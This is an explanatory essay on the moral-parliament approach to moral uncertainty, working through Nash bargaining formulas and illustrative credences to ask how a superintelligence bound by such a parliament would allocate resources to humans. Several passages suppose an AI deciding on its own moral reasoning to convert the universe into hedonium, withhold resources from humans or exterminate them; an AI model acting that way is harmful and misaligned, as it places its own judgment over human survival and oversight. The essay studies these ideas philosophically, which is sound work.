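# How a moral parliament would treat humanity: representation shares, disagreement points and trades

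## The moral parliament and the question put to it

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly that a person can consult when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, the delegates bargain with one another, and the person does whatever they decide. Philosophers devised it with ordinary human choices in mind, such as what to eat or where to give money. A superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any human, could also use one if it were trying to do what is right but didn't know what that was. If it obeyed its parliament, the delegates would decide the fate of humanity, among other matters, and the outcome might be anything from a flourishing civilisation to no humans at all.

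### Being unsure what is right

Kira is choosing her dinner from pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, invented her as a test case. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, but she has doubts about eating animals, and her belief divides among four moral views:

| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates' welfare counts too (30%) | All animals' welfare counts (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
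|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

(The curry counts as "wrong" in the first column only because that view demands the meal that produces the most human welfare, and Kira likes the pie better.)

Kira's trouble is moral uncertainty. She could know everything about the pig, the clams and her own palate and still not know what she ought to order. The percentages are her credences, or degrees of belief in each theory, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 40% is a credence of 0.4. The choice also matters more on some theories than on others. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines an option's choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to one theory. On the human-centred view, the three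 meals differ only by a little pleasure, so their choiceworthiness is nearly the same. On the view that forbids pork, the pie is far less choiceworthy than the other two. Each theory has its own scale, and there is no agreed way to compare a spoiled dinner on one with a broken prohibition on another.

In one sense, she should do whatever the true theory requires, but that doesn't help her decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate a second sense with a walker who packs waterproofs on a day that turns out dry. The walker didn't need them, but still decided well if rain was likely enough. They assume that moral doubt works in a similar way, so that a person can decide well given her moral credences. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, reject the parallel and hold that only the true morality bears on what a person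 ought to do. Anyone who agrees with Harman will think that a moral parliament answers no real question, though an agent in doubt still has to act.

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely theory. Kira would then choose the pork pie, which she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. Choosing the dish most likely to be permissible gives the linguine, at 50%, but ignores how wrong each dish is under each theory. The main rival to the parliament is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. That rule probably favours the curry, but it needs a common scale for all the theories, and a theory with enormous stakes can outweigh the others even at a tiny credence.

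### Bostrom's sketch

In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament as the best way he and his colleague Toby Ord had found so far to act under moral uncertainty. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability a person assigns to it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person acts on the result.

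Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the vote is a lottery, in which an action backed by 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of going ahead. Even a large party then has a reason to make concessions to a small one, because every vote against its preferred action lowers that action's chance. Unknown to the delegates, the parliament takes the action with the most votes, so the person using it never has to act on a random choice.

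Bargaining lets delegates for a theory with low credence gain influence on the issues they care about most. In Bostrom's example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness, and 90% in egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own good. The utilitarian delegates would let the egoists decide nearly everything in return for a concession on what utilitarians think most important. The person might then live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, which could destroy humanity or its future.

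Kira's parliament would have 100 delegates, split 40, 30, 10 and 20. Sixty want to rule out the pie, and the ten who speak for all animals also object strongly to the clams. Nobody objects strongly to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the curry is the most plausible outcome, and they are right not to claim more, since the story doesn't quantify how strongly the delegates object to each dish. The curry is the least likely of the three dishes to be permissible, at 30%, but it wins because the delegates who would prefer something else can accept it.

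Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and a bit "under-determined", and the gaps are large. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, reprints a comment in which Bostrom lists some of them. The delegates should not blackmail one another, but he and Ord had no full account of what that rules out. They also had not said who sets the agenda. A participant in the discussion raised another problem, in which the parliament has only one decision to make, between options A and B. A slightly more probable theory finds A a tiny bit better, while its rival finds A vastly worse. The rival has nothing to trade, so A seems bound to win, however much worse the rival finds it.

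### From voting to bargaining to a market

Newberry and Ord date the idea to 2006, a little before the blog post. Their report, the first formal statement of it by one of its originators, keeps the vote and the pretended lottery, and treats the parliament as a family of methods. Following the most likely theory amounts to a parliament in which the largest party rules alone. Maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to one in which delegates score every option, the highest total wins, and nobody may make deals. This is a useful way to compare the methods, but it also shows that calling something a "parliament" says little about its rules. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the rules completely may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

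Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already dropped the vote. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and use the Nash bargaining solution, the standard tool of bargaining theory. It selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, here with each gain weighted by credence. Gains are measured from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For a union and an employer, that is a strike, and both sides can estimate what they would lose. For the theories in one person's head, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say plainly that no obvious fact determines what would happen. Somebody therefore has to choose the disagreement point. The choice affects the deal, because no theory will accept one that leaves it worse off than disagreement would, and a theory with little to lose from a breakdown can hold out for more.

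In 2019 they tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), reaches a milder verdict, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) replaces the parliament with a marketplace, developing an idea that *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) put forward in rougher form. Each theory owns a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. It can spend that share alone or contract with the other theories. If they fail to agree, each theory spends its own share.

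One of their cases comes close to the question about humanity. Jane wants to give away her savings and is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is a grave wrong. Without a deal, the first theory's representative would fund fertility treatment and the second's would fund contraception, and the two gifts would cancel out. Both representatives see some value in malaria nets for living children, though neither ranks them first, so they sign a contract to spend all the money on nets. Both gain because they prefer this to achieving nothing. Two theories with opposed views about whether there should be more people thus agree to help the people who already exist.

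### What would humans get?

The question is what humans would get if an agent with almost unlimited power were in Jane's place. This agent can reshape everything within its reach, including the matter and energy that humans need to stay alive. It wants to act morally, is unsure which moral theory is true, and does what its parliament decides.

Such an agent would certainly know more facts than we do, but facts alone leave a good deal open. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know exactly how the tax would hurt people now and help people later, but they still don't know how to weigh the two groups against each other. A superintelligence could predict the effects of every policy perfectly and still face the same uncertainty.

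Perhaps it would also be better than us at ethics and would work out the answer. Its parliament would then have a single party and nothing to negotiate, which need not be good news. A Forethought essay on whether to hand decisions over to AI systems discusses the worry that they might discover moral truths that are alien to us and bad by current human values. But the answer may not come so easily. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that human moral views will converge only to a very limited degree. People with different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but those goods are useful for almost any aim, so the agreement may not go very deep. An agent that could bring about any final aim directly would have to face their disagreement about which final aims to pursue.

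The evidence about ethics may be thin as well. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks why our species, with its peculiar evolutionary path and troubled history, should be especially reliable at finding moral truths. He is criticising human overconfidence, and he allows that far more advanced minds elsewhere might do better. An AI system that learned most of its ethics from human writing would have some reason to share this doubt. Bostrom also suggests keeping resources in reserve until one knows more. An uncertain agent might well do this, and it would favour keeping humans alive in the meantime, because extinction is irreversible. But he also warns that an exclusive focus on human welfare may itself be objectionable, so delegates for theories that protect humans can't count on the support of every other delegate.

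None of this proves that a superintelligence would remain uncertain, but the question arises even if it isn't very uncertain. A 5% credence in a moral theory gives that theory five delegates in a hundred, and they may have something to trade.

That is also why the parliament's verdict can differ from that of the most likely theory. An agent might have 60% credence in a theory that would put every last resource to some non-human use and 40% in a theory that wants existing humans kept alive. If it follows the most likely theory, humans get nothing. In a parliament, the minority's delegates can bargain, and they have a good chance of securing human survival if it takes little from the majority. If the credences were swapped, humans would get everything under the most likely theory, but in a parliament the delegates who favor them would have to give something up.

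Another defect of following the likeliest theory is that the result depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone 90% sure of utilitarianism but evenly divided among ten versions of it, with the other 10% in egoism. Each version gets 9%, so egoism counts as the likeliest theory and the person follows it. An agent that had thought hard about ethics would probably distinguish many versions of each view, and it would be absurd for humanity's fate to depend on how finely it had divided them. In a parliament, delegates from the ten versions act together on any matter where they agree.

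### The choices to make, in order

To get a verdict about humanity out of a parliament, one has to settle these points:

1. Which theories have delegates, and how each of them ranks the possible futures. A theory may want humans to flourish, may be indifferent to them except as a use of resources, or may prefer that they not exist.
2. How credence becomes bargaining power. Delegates, weights in a formula and shares of property are all ways of making power proportional to belief, and they needn't lead to the same outcome.
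3. What follows if the talks fail. One can fix the disagreement point from outside, for instance at human extinction or at the world as it now stands, or derive it from the theories themselves.
4. Which issues are on the table together. Delegates who bargain over human survival alone have less to offer one another than delegates who bargain over everything the agent will ever do.
5. What to do with a verdict that comes out as a lottery, such as a 40% chance that humanity survives.
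6. Whether delegates may make threats, and what to do about a theory that gains by making them.

The rules for each step come from the philosophers named above and from game theory. The numbers about humanity, starting with the 60% and 40% just given, are illustrative credences and resource shares, chosen for this reference to keep the arithmetic easy to check. They are not estimates of what any real AI system believes or would do.

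## Setting out what each theory wants for humans

Moral theories are usually stated as principles, such as "produce the most happiness" or "never kill", but delegates need more than a principle to bargain. A deal will probably not produce any delegate's favourite future, so they also need to know how good the second-best and tenth-best futures are. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a method from economics that works this out from how gambles rank under a theory. The method scores one very good future 1 and one very bad future 0. A third future scores 0.7 if, according to the theory, it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the good future and a 30% chance of the bad one.

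The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for temperature scales, so these scores still can't be compared across theories. Doubling every score of one theory would change nothing. Within a single theory, the scores show what risks its delegates would take to get something better.

### Three model theories

The welfare-maximising theory (W), a form of total utilitarianism, holds that all resources should be turned into the greatest total wellbeing, in whatever minds produce it best. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) points out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the accessible universe, and that every year of delay means that fewer of those people ever live. They needn't be human. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) argues that digital minds could far exceed humans, in several ways, in how much they benefit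 from a given amount of resources. If so, W implies that a human body is a poor use of matter, and W's delegates would put that matter to better use even though they have nothing against humans.

The human-protecting theory, H, wants existing humans kept alive and able to flourish. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, ask whether we should replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect if everyone would die in the process. They call this the Difficult Question and list several reasons for saying no. Human extinction would be a great loss, whatever came afterwards. It also seems unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love. And some people value keeping things roughly as they are, as conservationists do with forests. None of these reasons requires believing that humans matter more than other species, a belief Baum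 and Owe firmly reject. They think most of the difficulty concerns whoever is alive when the question comes up.

The extinction-preferring theory, N, ranks a world without sentient life first. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, describes one way to arrive at this ranking. An AI accepts the utilitarian aim of maximising pleasure minus suffering, then discovers that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total is then zero, which the AI reaches by exterminating everyone. Most people report being fairly happy, but Haggstrom sees no reason why evolution couldn't have deluded us about that. So W and N can share a moral principle and disagree only about how much sentient beings enjoy and suffer.

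Other people hold views close to N because they give suffering much more weight than happiness, or because they think it wrong to create anyone, as the anti-natalist in Jane's case does. Many of them would stop short of killing. An anti-natalist can consistently let everyone now alive grow old in peace, and Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that people who want to reduce suffering could often gain by compromising with those who have other values. N is the most extreme of these views. Unlike H's delegates, N's delegates can't be content with a small region of their own, because they think sentient life anywhere makes the outcome worse. If failed talks would also lead to extinction, they lose nothing by blocking any agreement.

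### Resources and protections

Under H, humans would get resources, meaning matter, energy and territory. They would also get protections: nobody could kill them or ruin their habitat, and they could govern themselves.

Resources are easy to divide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who can split his budget between fighting poverty and helping animals in any proportion, and an agent allocating galaxies could do the same. Protections are harder to divide. A person either lives or dies, so the agent would have to spare some people and not others, or give everyone a chance of survival. A habitat can be smaller or larger, but half the oxygen people need would not keep them alive. Self-government is easier to split, because humans could run their own affairs on Earth and have no say over other galaxies.

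H's delegates need to ask for both protections and resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that humans could lose out even if nobody violated their rights, because digital minds that benefit more from resources might have stronger moral claims to them. A promise not to kill anyone would do little to protect humans if the agent were allowed to take all the sunlight. Resources without protections could leave humans well fed in something like a zoo. Baum and Owe consider the possibility that superior beings would keep us as pets or historical specimens, and find it hard to see much value in preserving life from Earth without preserving Earth.

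The package therefore has to include a place to live. The needed share, s, is the fraction of everything available that the package takes up.

### A preserve for humans

Bostrom proposed a package of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Haggstrom quotes. Bostrom imagines an AI that tries to do what is morally right and concludes that it should maximise pleasure. It converts the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we probably all die. Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years, and convert everything else into hedonium. The result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms", and he thinks someone could choose it and still place great weight on morality.

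Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the Milky Way preserve but denies that it is consistent with taking this morality seriously. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the pleasure in all the other galaxies is irrelevant to it. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive in the preserve, where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived. Excusing this by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion people are still alive.

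If W is true, the objection is hard to answer, but the fraction matters to an agent that is unsure whether W is true. Suppose the Milky Way contains one ten-billionth of the resources. According to W, losing it is then exactly as bad as a one-in-ten-billion risk of losing everything. W's delegates would give up the galaxy for anything worth slightly more to them.

W's delegates would want something in return, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky is writing about AI systems that don't care about us at all. An agent with some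 credence in H does care somewhat, but W's delegates don't. They have no reason to spare us just because it would take few resources, so the pressure to do so has to come from H's delegates.

Baum and Owe expand the idea of a preserve into a family of proposals. In their Earth-Cosmos Binary, Earth and some region around it remain for humans and other life from Earth, while the rest of the accessible cosmos is used for "radical optimization", which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary is, what counts as value outside it, and what happens inside it.

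Their main argument is that each side gives up very little. The optimisers lose a tiny region. The inhabitants of the preserve lose the chance to spread beyond it, but humanity has so far sent only five probes out of the Solar System, and most of life on Earth could go on much as before. The arrangement is also a hedge, because the preserve would still have some value if the optimisation went wrong and the agent filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces instead of happiness.

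Both sides could still object. A committed optimiser can say that turning a desert into a forest is better than preserving the desert, and that the same reasoning applies to Earth. Baum and Owe call this logic sound and admit that they can't definitively reject it. A cosmic preservationist can say that lifeless planets and natural astronomical processes have value too, and that it is parochial to impose ideas from Earth on them. Baum and Owe are less sympathetic to this objection. Earth seems to them far more valuable than any dead planet we know of, so transforming dead planets looks like an improvement. They judge the case for the binary strong but not conclusive.

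The cosmic preservationists matter for the model because H doesn't represent them. They would gain almost nothing from a human preserve, and if they had delegates, those delegates would mainly oppose W's plans for the other galaxies.

### How much humans would need

How small the needed share is depends on how far the agent can reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything sent out from Earth today could eventually affect a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. Everything further away is out of reach for good, because the expansion of space carries it off too quickly. An astronomy paper, *A Map of the Universe*, puts the limit slightly closer and estimates that there are about 2 × 10²¹ stars within it, against some 200 billion in the Milky Way. Dividing one figure by another gives rough values for s:

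| Set aside for humans | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on Earth | the Sun's output | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| The Solar System | stars in the Milky Way | 1 in 200 billion |
| The Solar System | reachable stars | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ |
| The Milky Way | reachable stars | 1 in 10 billion |
| The Local Group (55 galaxies, including ours) | reachable galaxies | 1 in 360 million |

Bare survival would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone's, as Yudkowsky notes. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. However, growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, and H requires more than keeping human bodies running.

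These figures overstate the case for sparing us, because they count all resources as equally useful to W. An agent that had just come to power might control only Earth, and humans would then need a large share of what it had. Those are also the resources it would use to build its first spacecraft. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a short post on LessWrong, warns that even a superintelligence with good values might sacrifice the people on Earth if that let it colonise the universe sooner.

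Ord's figures give a rough estimate of the loss from a delay. The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or some three galaxies, so on W, waiting six months is about as bad as giving up the whole Milky Way. The loss is still tiny as a fraction, since it would take 50 million years of waiting to lose 1%. On W, the loss from sparing humanity could easily be greater than the sunlight we use, but if the agent can leave the Solar System at all, it is hard to see how the loss could come near 1%.

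### Enough, or always more

A theory has a needed share only if some amount would be enough for it. *notes on the possibility of moral progress 1*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, describes a convenient case in which one theory wants to fill the universe with beings built for welfare, while another wants *Homo sapiens* to continue but doesn't much care how many of us there are. Setting aside a small region for humans satisfies both almost perfectly.

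Under other versions of H, humans would need a larger share to produce the same score. The table compares three versions, assuming that W's score falls linearly as humans' share rises. In the middle version, H's score is the square root of the share, so each addition raises it by less than the one before. In the last version, every extra galaxy raises the score by the same amount. The numbers are illustrative.

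| Share for humans | W | H, satisfied at 1% | H, diminishing gains | H, every galaxy counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Both theories can score at least 0.99 with the satisfied version. With the last version, their scores always add up to 1, and W loses whatever humans gain.

The same forum post questions whether many real theories are easy to satisfy. A theory may require only that humanity survive but still hold that more flourishing would be better, though not obligatory. Its delegates would then keep asking for more after the survival requirement was met. Bostrom's preserve supports this doubt, since one star would be enough for survival alone and he suggests about 200 billion.

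Some people want humans to steer the future, and no preserve, however large, would satisfy them. If humans are to decide what happens in every galaxy, their claim covers all resources, including those they never use. The delegates could split this claim only by giving humans authority over some regions or some kinds of decision. This version of H would do badly in the Earth-Cosmos Binary, even if the humans lived comfortably.

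The satisfied version is therefore the most favourable for a deal. It is also the simplest, and H stands for this version from here on.

### The one-issue case

Suppose the parliament must decide only whether humans survive, and only W and H have delegates. The credence in H is p = 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for W. The needed share is s = 0.01, a hundred million times the Milky Way's share of the reachable stars. This is generous to W, but with a realistic figure the digits that matter would come only after a long row of nines.

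The delegates choose q, the probability that humans survive, from 0 to 1. H's score is q. W scores 1 if it gets all the resources and 0 if it gets none. If humans survive, W gets 1 − s of the resources, and otherwise it gets everything. Its expected score is therefore q(1 − s) + (1 − q) = 1 − sq.

| Survival chance q | W's score, 1 − 0.01q | H's score, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
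| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

In the table, W's loss of 0.01 and H's gain of 1 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that humans must survive. With these scores, expected choiceworthiness is 0.8(1 − 0.01q) + 0.2q = 0.8 + 0.192q, which is highest when survival is certain. But we could equally rescale W, without changing the theory, so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best still scores 1. W's score then becomes 1 − q, the total becomes 0.8 − 0.6q, and the best choice is extinction.

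The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that it selects the same option however one labels each theory's scale, as long as the disagreement point stays the same outcome. The theories still conflict, because every increase in q is better according to H and worse according to W. The conflict is lopsided because H's delegates have nothing to offer in exchange while survival is the only issue.

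### Views that don't fit

Some people believe that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the gain. On an ordinary scale, a terrible outcome is worth risking for a modest benefit if the risk is small enough. A believer in absolute rights accepts no such risk of murder, so no finite score is low enough to represent how bad murder is on this view. One could give the theory a 0 if the agent kills everyone and a 1 if it spares them, but that turns it into H, under which a 99% chance of survival is nearly as good as certainty, while a believer in absolute rights would reject the plan for its 1% chance of mass murder. Keeping forbidden options off the agenda would respect the view better, but then a theory with 1% credence could veto anything.

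Rights also concern who does what. H gives the same score to a future in which the agent kills us and one in which it lets us die out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this in one example by scoring actions. On commonsense morality, they score killing one person 19 points worse than letting two die, while a choice between two charities makes a difference of one point. This captures the distinction between killing and letting die, but it doesn't make the prohibition on killing absolute, because twenty such charity decisions would outweigh a killing.

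Other theories are hard to model because of how they rank gambles. A very cautious one might judge every plan by its worst possible result, so that a 99% chance of survival would be as bad as no chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it "a little awkward" that their model excludes such views and say they don't know how to adapt it. The model also can't handle infinite value, because it requires bounded scores. Baum and Owe mention a common supposition that infinity plus anything is still infinity. On that supposition, if W allowed for infinite wellbeing elsewhere, it would give no reason to object to a human preserve or to the loss of half the galaxies.

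Finally, a theory may rank futures without specifying how much better one is than another. Suppose a theory ranks human flourishing first, bare survival second and extinction last. Scoring these 1, 0.5 and 0 would commit the theory's delegates to treating bare survival as equal in value to a coin toss between flourishing and extinction, though the ranking gives no basis for the 0.5. Philosophers have explored voting rules for such theories, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think voting is unsuitable for theories that do specify how much better one future is than another, and a real parliament would probably contain both kinds.

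## Turning credence into bargaining power

When every theory in the parliament specifies how much better one future is than another, the delegates can bargain over numbers. They still need a rule for choosing among the possible deals, and credence has to enter it somewhere. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put credence in the exponents of the Nash bargaining solution. For each possible deal, one takes each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raises it to the power of that theory's credence, and multiplies the results. The parliament chooses the deal with the largest product. With two theories, the product is

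(W's gain)^(1 − p) × (H's gain)^p

If the credences are 0.8 and 0.2, this ranks deals in the same order as a product in which W's gain appears four times and H's gain once. A deal that gives one theory no gain has a product of zero, however good it is for the others. So every theory with any credence gains something if there is a deal from which all of them gain.

### The simplest division

Take the version of H under which every extra galaxy for humans counts equally. Let x be the share of all resources that goes to humans, so that H scores x and W scores 1 − x. Without a deal, suppose that both score 0: humans die out and the agent leaves everything unused. The gains are then the same as the scores. With p = 0.2, some of the products are:

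| Humans' share x | (1 − x)^0.8 × x^0.2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.580 |
| 20% | 0.606 |
| 30% | 0.591 |
| 50% | 0.500 |

The best share is 20%, which equals the credence in H. The best share x equals the credence p whatever the credence is. The logarithm of the product is (1 − p) log(1 − x) + p log x, which peaks where its slope is zero. There, p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p.

One can see why by moving another 1% of all resources to humans at that point. This would raise H's gain from 20% to 21%, a relative increase of 5%, and lower W's from 80% to 79%, a relative decrease of 1.25%. Weighted by credence, the two changes cancel, since 0.2 × 5% and 0.8 × 1.25% are both 1%.

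The match between share and credence depends on each theory's score rising in a straight line with its share of the money. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. The health theory's score is the square root of its share, so its delegates would accept 36% of the money for certain in place of a 60% chance of all of it. If the donor would otherwise draw lots between the theories, the Nash solution gives health only about half of the money. If neither theory gets anything without a deal, health gets even less, about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why the delegates' dislike of risk should cost their theory money. That objection is fair if the square root only describes an attitude to gambles, but the smaller share is less odd if the square root reflects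 a belief that the first dollars do the most good.

### Nash's conditions

John Nash arrived at the plain product, without exponents, in 1950. He showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues set out. For a parliament, they amount to this:

1. Rescaling one theory's scores doesn't change the deal.
2. No other available deal is better for one theory and at least as good for the rest.
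3. Theories in identical positions end up with identical scores.
4. Taking away an option that the delegates weren't going to choose doesn't change their choice.

The third condition must be dropped if theories with different credences are to have different amounts of power. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies how agents too far apart to communicate might still cooperate, reviews this case. The other three conditions then allow any positive exponents that add up to 1. They don't require the exponents to equal the credences, so whoever sets up the parliament has to add that requirement.

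Models of haggling also support the Nash solution. In these models, the parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small chance that the talks collapse for good. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the deal that rational parties reach approaches the Nash solution. A less patient party gets a worse deal, so unequal exponents can represent unequal patience. But moral theories don't differ in patience, and they don't actually make offers. The models therefore give some reason to think that the Nash solution describes bargaining sensibly, but they don't explain why credence should give a theory bargaining power.

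### No common scale

The first condition removes a difficulty that arose in the one-issue case, where q is the chance of survival. Rescaling W's score from 1 − 0.01q to 1 − q changed the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness from certain survival to extinction.

The Nash solution selects the same option on both scales. On the first scale, a breakdown in which W gets nothing scores 0, so W's gain is 1 − 0.01q. On the second scale, the same breakdown scores −99, so W's gain is 1 − q + 99, or 100 − q. This is 100 times the first gain for every value of q. Every product therefore rises by the same factor, and the ranking of the options does not change.

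Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an important advantage, but it also has a drawback. Suppose that human extinction is the worst thing that could ever happen according to one theory, and only slightly bad according to another. If extinction and survival are the only options, the Nash solution doesn't reflect this difference. The delegates would have to bargain over several issues at once for it to reflect how much more important one issue is than the others under a given theory.

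### Identical copies

If an agent follows only its likeliest theory, the result depends on how it counts theories. With 60% credence in W and 40% in H, it follows W and humans get nothing. If it splits W into two versions that differ only in wording, at 30% each, H becomes the likeliest theory and humans get everything.

Under the Nash solution, the split has no effect. The two copies of W contribute (1 − x)^0.3 × (1 − x)^0.3, which equals (1 − x)^0.6, so humans get 40% before and after.

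This also gives a reason for using credence itself as the exponent. If we used the square of the credence instead, the exponents before the split would be 0.36 for W and 0.16 for H, and humans would get 31%. After the split, W's two copies would have exponents of 0.09 each, and humans would get 47%. If a theory's exponent depends only on its own credence, it must be proportional to that credence for such splits not to matter.

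Humans' share can stay the same even when the versions of a theory differ, as real ones usually do. Delegates for one version of W might want simple pleasure everywhere while delegates for the other want rich and varied minds, and they would disagree over how to use whatever humans don't get. Humans still get 40% as long as each version's score is proportional to the amount the two groups have to divide.

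### Exponents, delegates, property and chances

Credence can also determine how many delegates a theory has, how much property it owns, or how likely it is to decide everything. This table compares the four approaches, again with p = 0.2. In the last three rows, the delegates make no deals.

| Credence sets | Humans' share, if every galaxy counts equally | Survival chance, if 1% of resources is enough |
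|---|---|---|
| exponents, with nothing for anyone if talks fail | 20% | 100% |
| numbers of delegates, under majority voting | none | 0% |
| the chance of deciding everything | a 20% chance of everything | 20% |
| a share of the resources | 20% | 100% |

In the first column, all the approaches except majority voting give humans a fifth of the resources on average. The second column varies more, because a fifth of the property is twenty times what humans need, while a one-fifth chance of making the decision still leaves them an 80% chance of extinction.

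Representing credence by numbers of delegates is also impractical when credences are small, because a theory with 0.5% credence would get half a delegate in a parliament of 100. Newberry and Ord suggest enlarging the parliament until every theory has a whole number of delegates, which works but could take billions of seats if some credences are tiny. Exponents avoid this problem because they can be as small as needed.

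Kaczmarek and colleagues combine the approaches. They divide the property by credence and then use the plain Nash product, without exponents, to choose among contracts. Credence already determines what each theory can fall back on, so exponents would count it twice. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the choice between the two products as unimportant for their purposes, but it matters when a theory has copies. In an example of Treutlein's, three players divide a surplus, and two of them have exactly the same aims. The plain product contains the shared gain twice, so it gives their common cause two-thirds of the surplus. If the two were a single player, their cause would get half. In the marketplace, then, splitting H into two copies wouldn't change how much property H's side owned, but it could win that side more of the benefit from trade. To prevent this, one would have to merge identical theories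 first or use the exponents.

### How much credence secures survival

The result x = p doesn't hold for the satisfied version of H, which wants only the needed share s, because its delegates have no use for 20% of the universe if 1% is enough. We can find what they get by starting from a deal in which humans are certain to survive. If a breakdown again leaves nothing for anyone, W gains 0.99 from this deal and H gains 1.

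W's delegates propose cutting the survival chance by one in a thousand. This would lower H's gain by 0.1% and raise W's by 0.00001, which is about 0.001% of what W already has. Weighted by the credences of 0.2 in H and 0.8 in W, the loss is 0.02% and the gain is about 0.0008%. The cut would therefore reduce the product, so the parliament rejects it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition for the solution to settle wholly on one theory's option. Translated to this case, humans are certain to survive if

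p/(1 − p) ≥ (A/B) × (C/D)

where:

- A is what W loses if humans survive instead of dying out
- B is how much better survival is than a breakdown, according to W
- C is how much better survival is than a breakdown, according to H
- D is how much better survival is than extinction, according to H.

The original condition uses ">", but a tie is enough. If everyone gets nothing when bargaining breaks down, A is s, B is 1 − s, and C and D are both 1. The condition becomes p/(1 − p) ≥ s/(1 − s), which simplifies to p ≥ s. Humans are certain to survive if the credence in H is at least the share of resources they need. Below that threshold, their chance of survival is p/s, so they have a 50% chance if the credence is half of what they need.

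The same condition covers less extreme compromises. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option is perfect on the first theory and worthless on the second, another is the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. The compromise wins whenever each theory has at least 30% credence, because each gives up 0.3 by accepting it. A preserve for humans needs far less support, since W gives up only 0.01.

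Above the threshold, extra credence is useless to a satisfied H. Its delegates already have everything they want. The other two versions of H from the previous section would continue to gain:

| Credence in H | Every galaxy counts equally | Diminishing gains | Satisfied at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | a 50% chance of 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 1% |

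The threshold is 1% if W's delegates would lose everything without a deal. If they would still get half of all resources, they would have less to lose, and the threshold would double to 2%.

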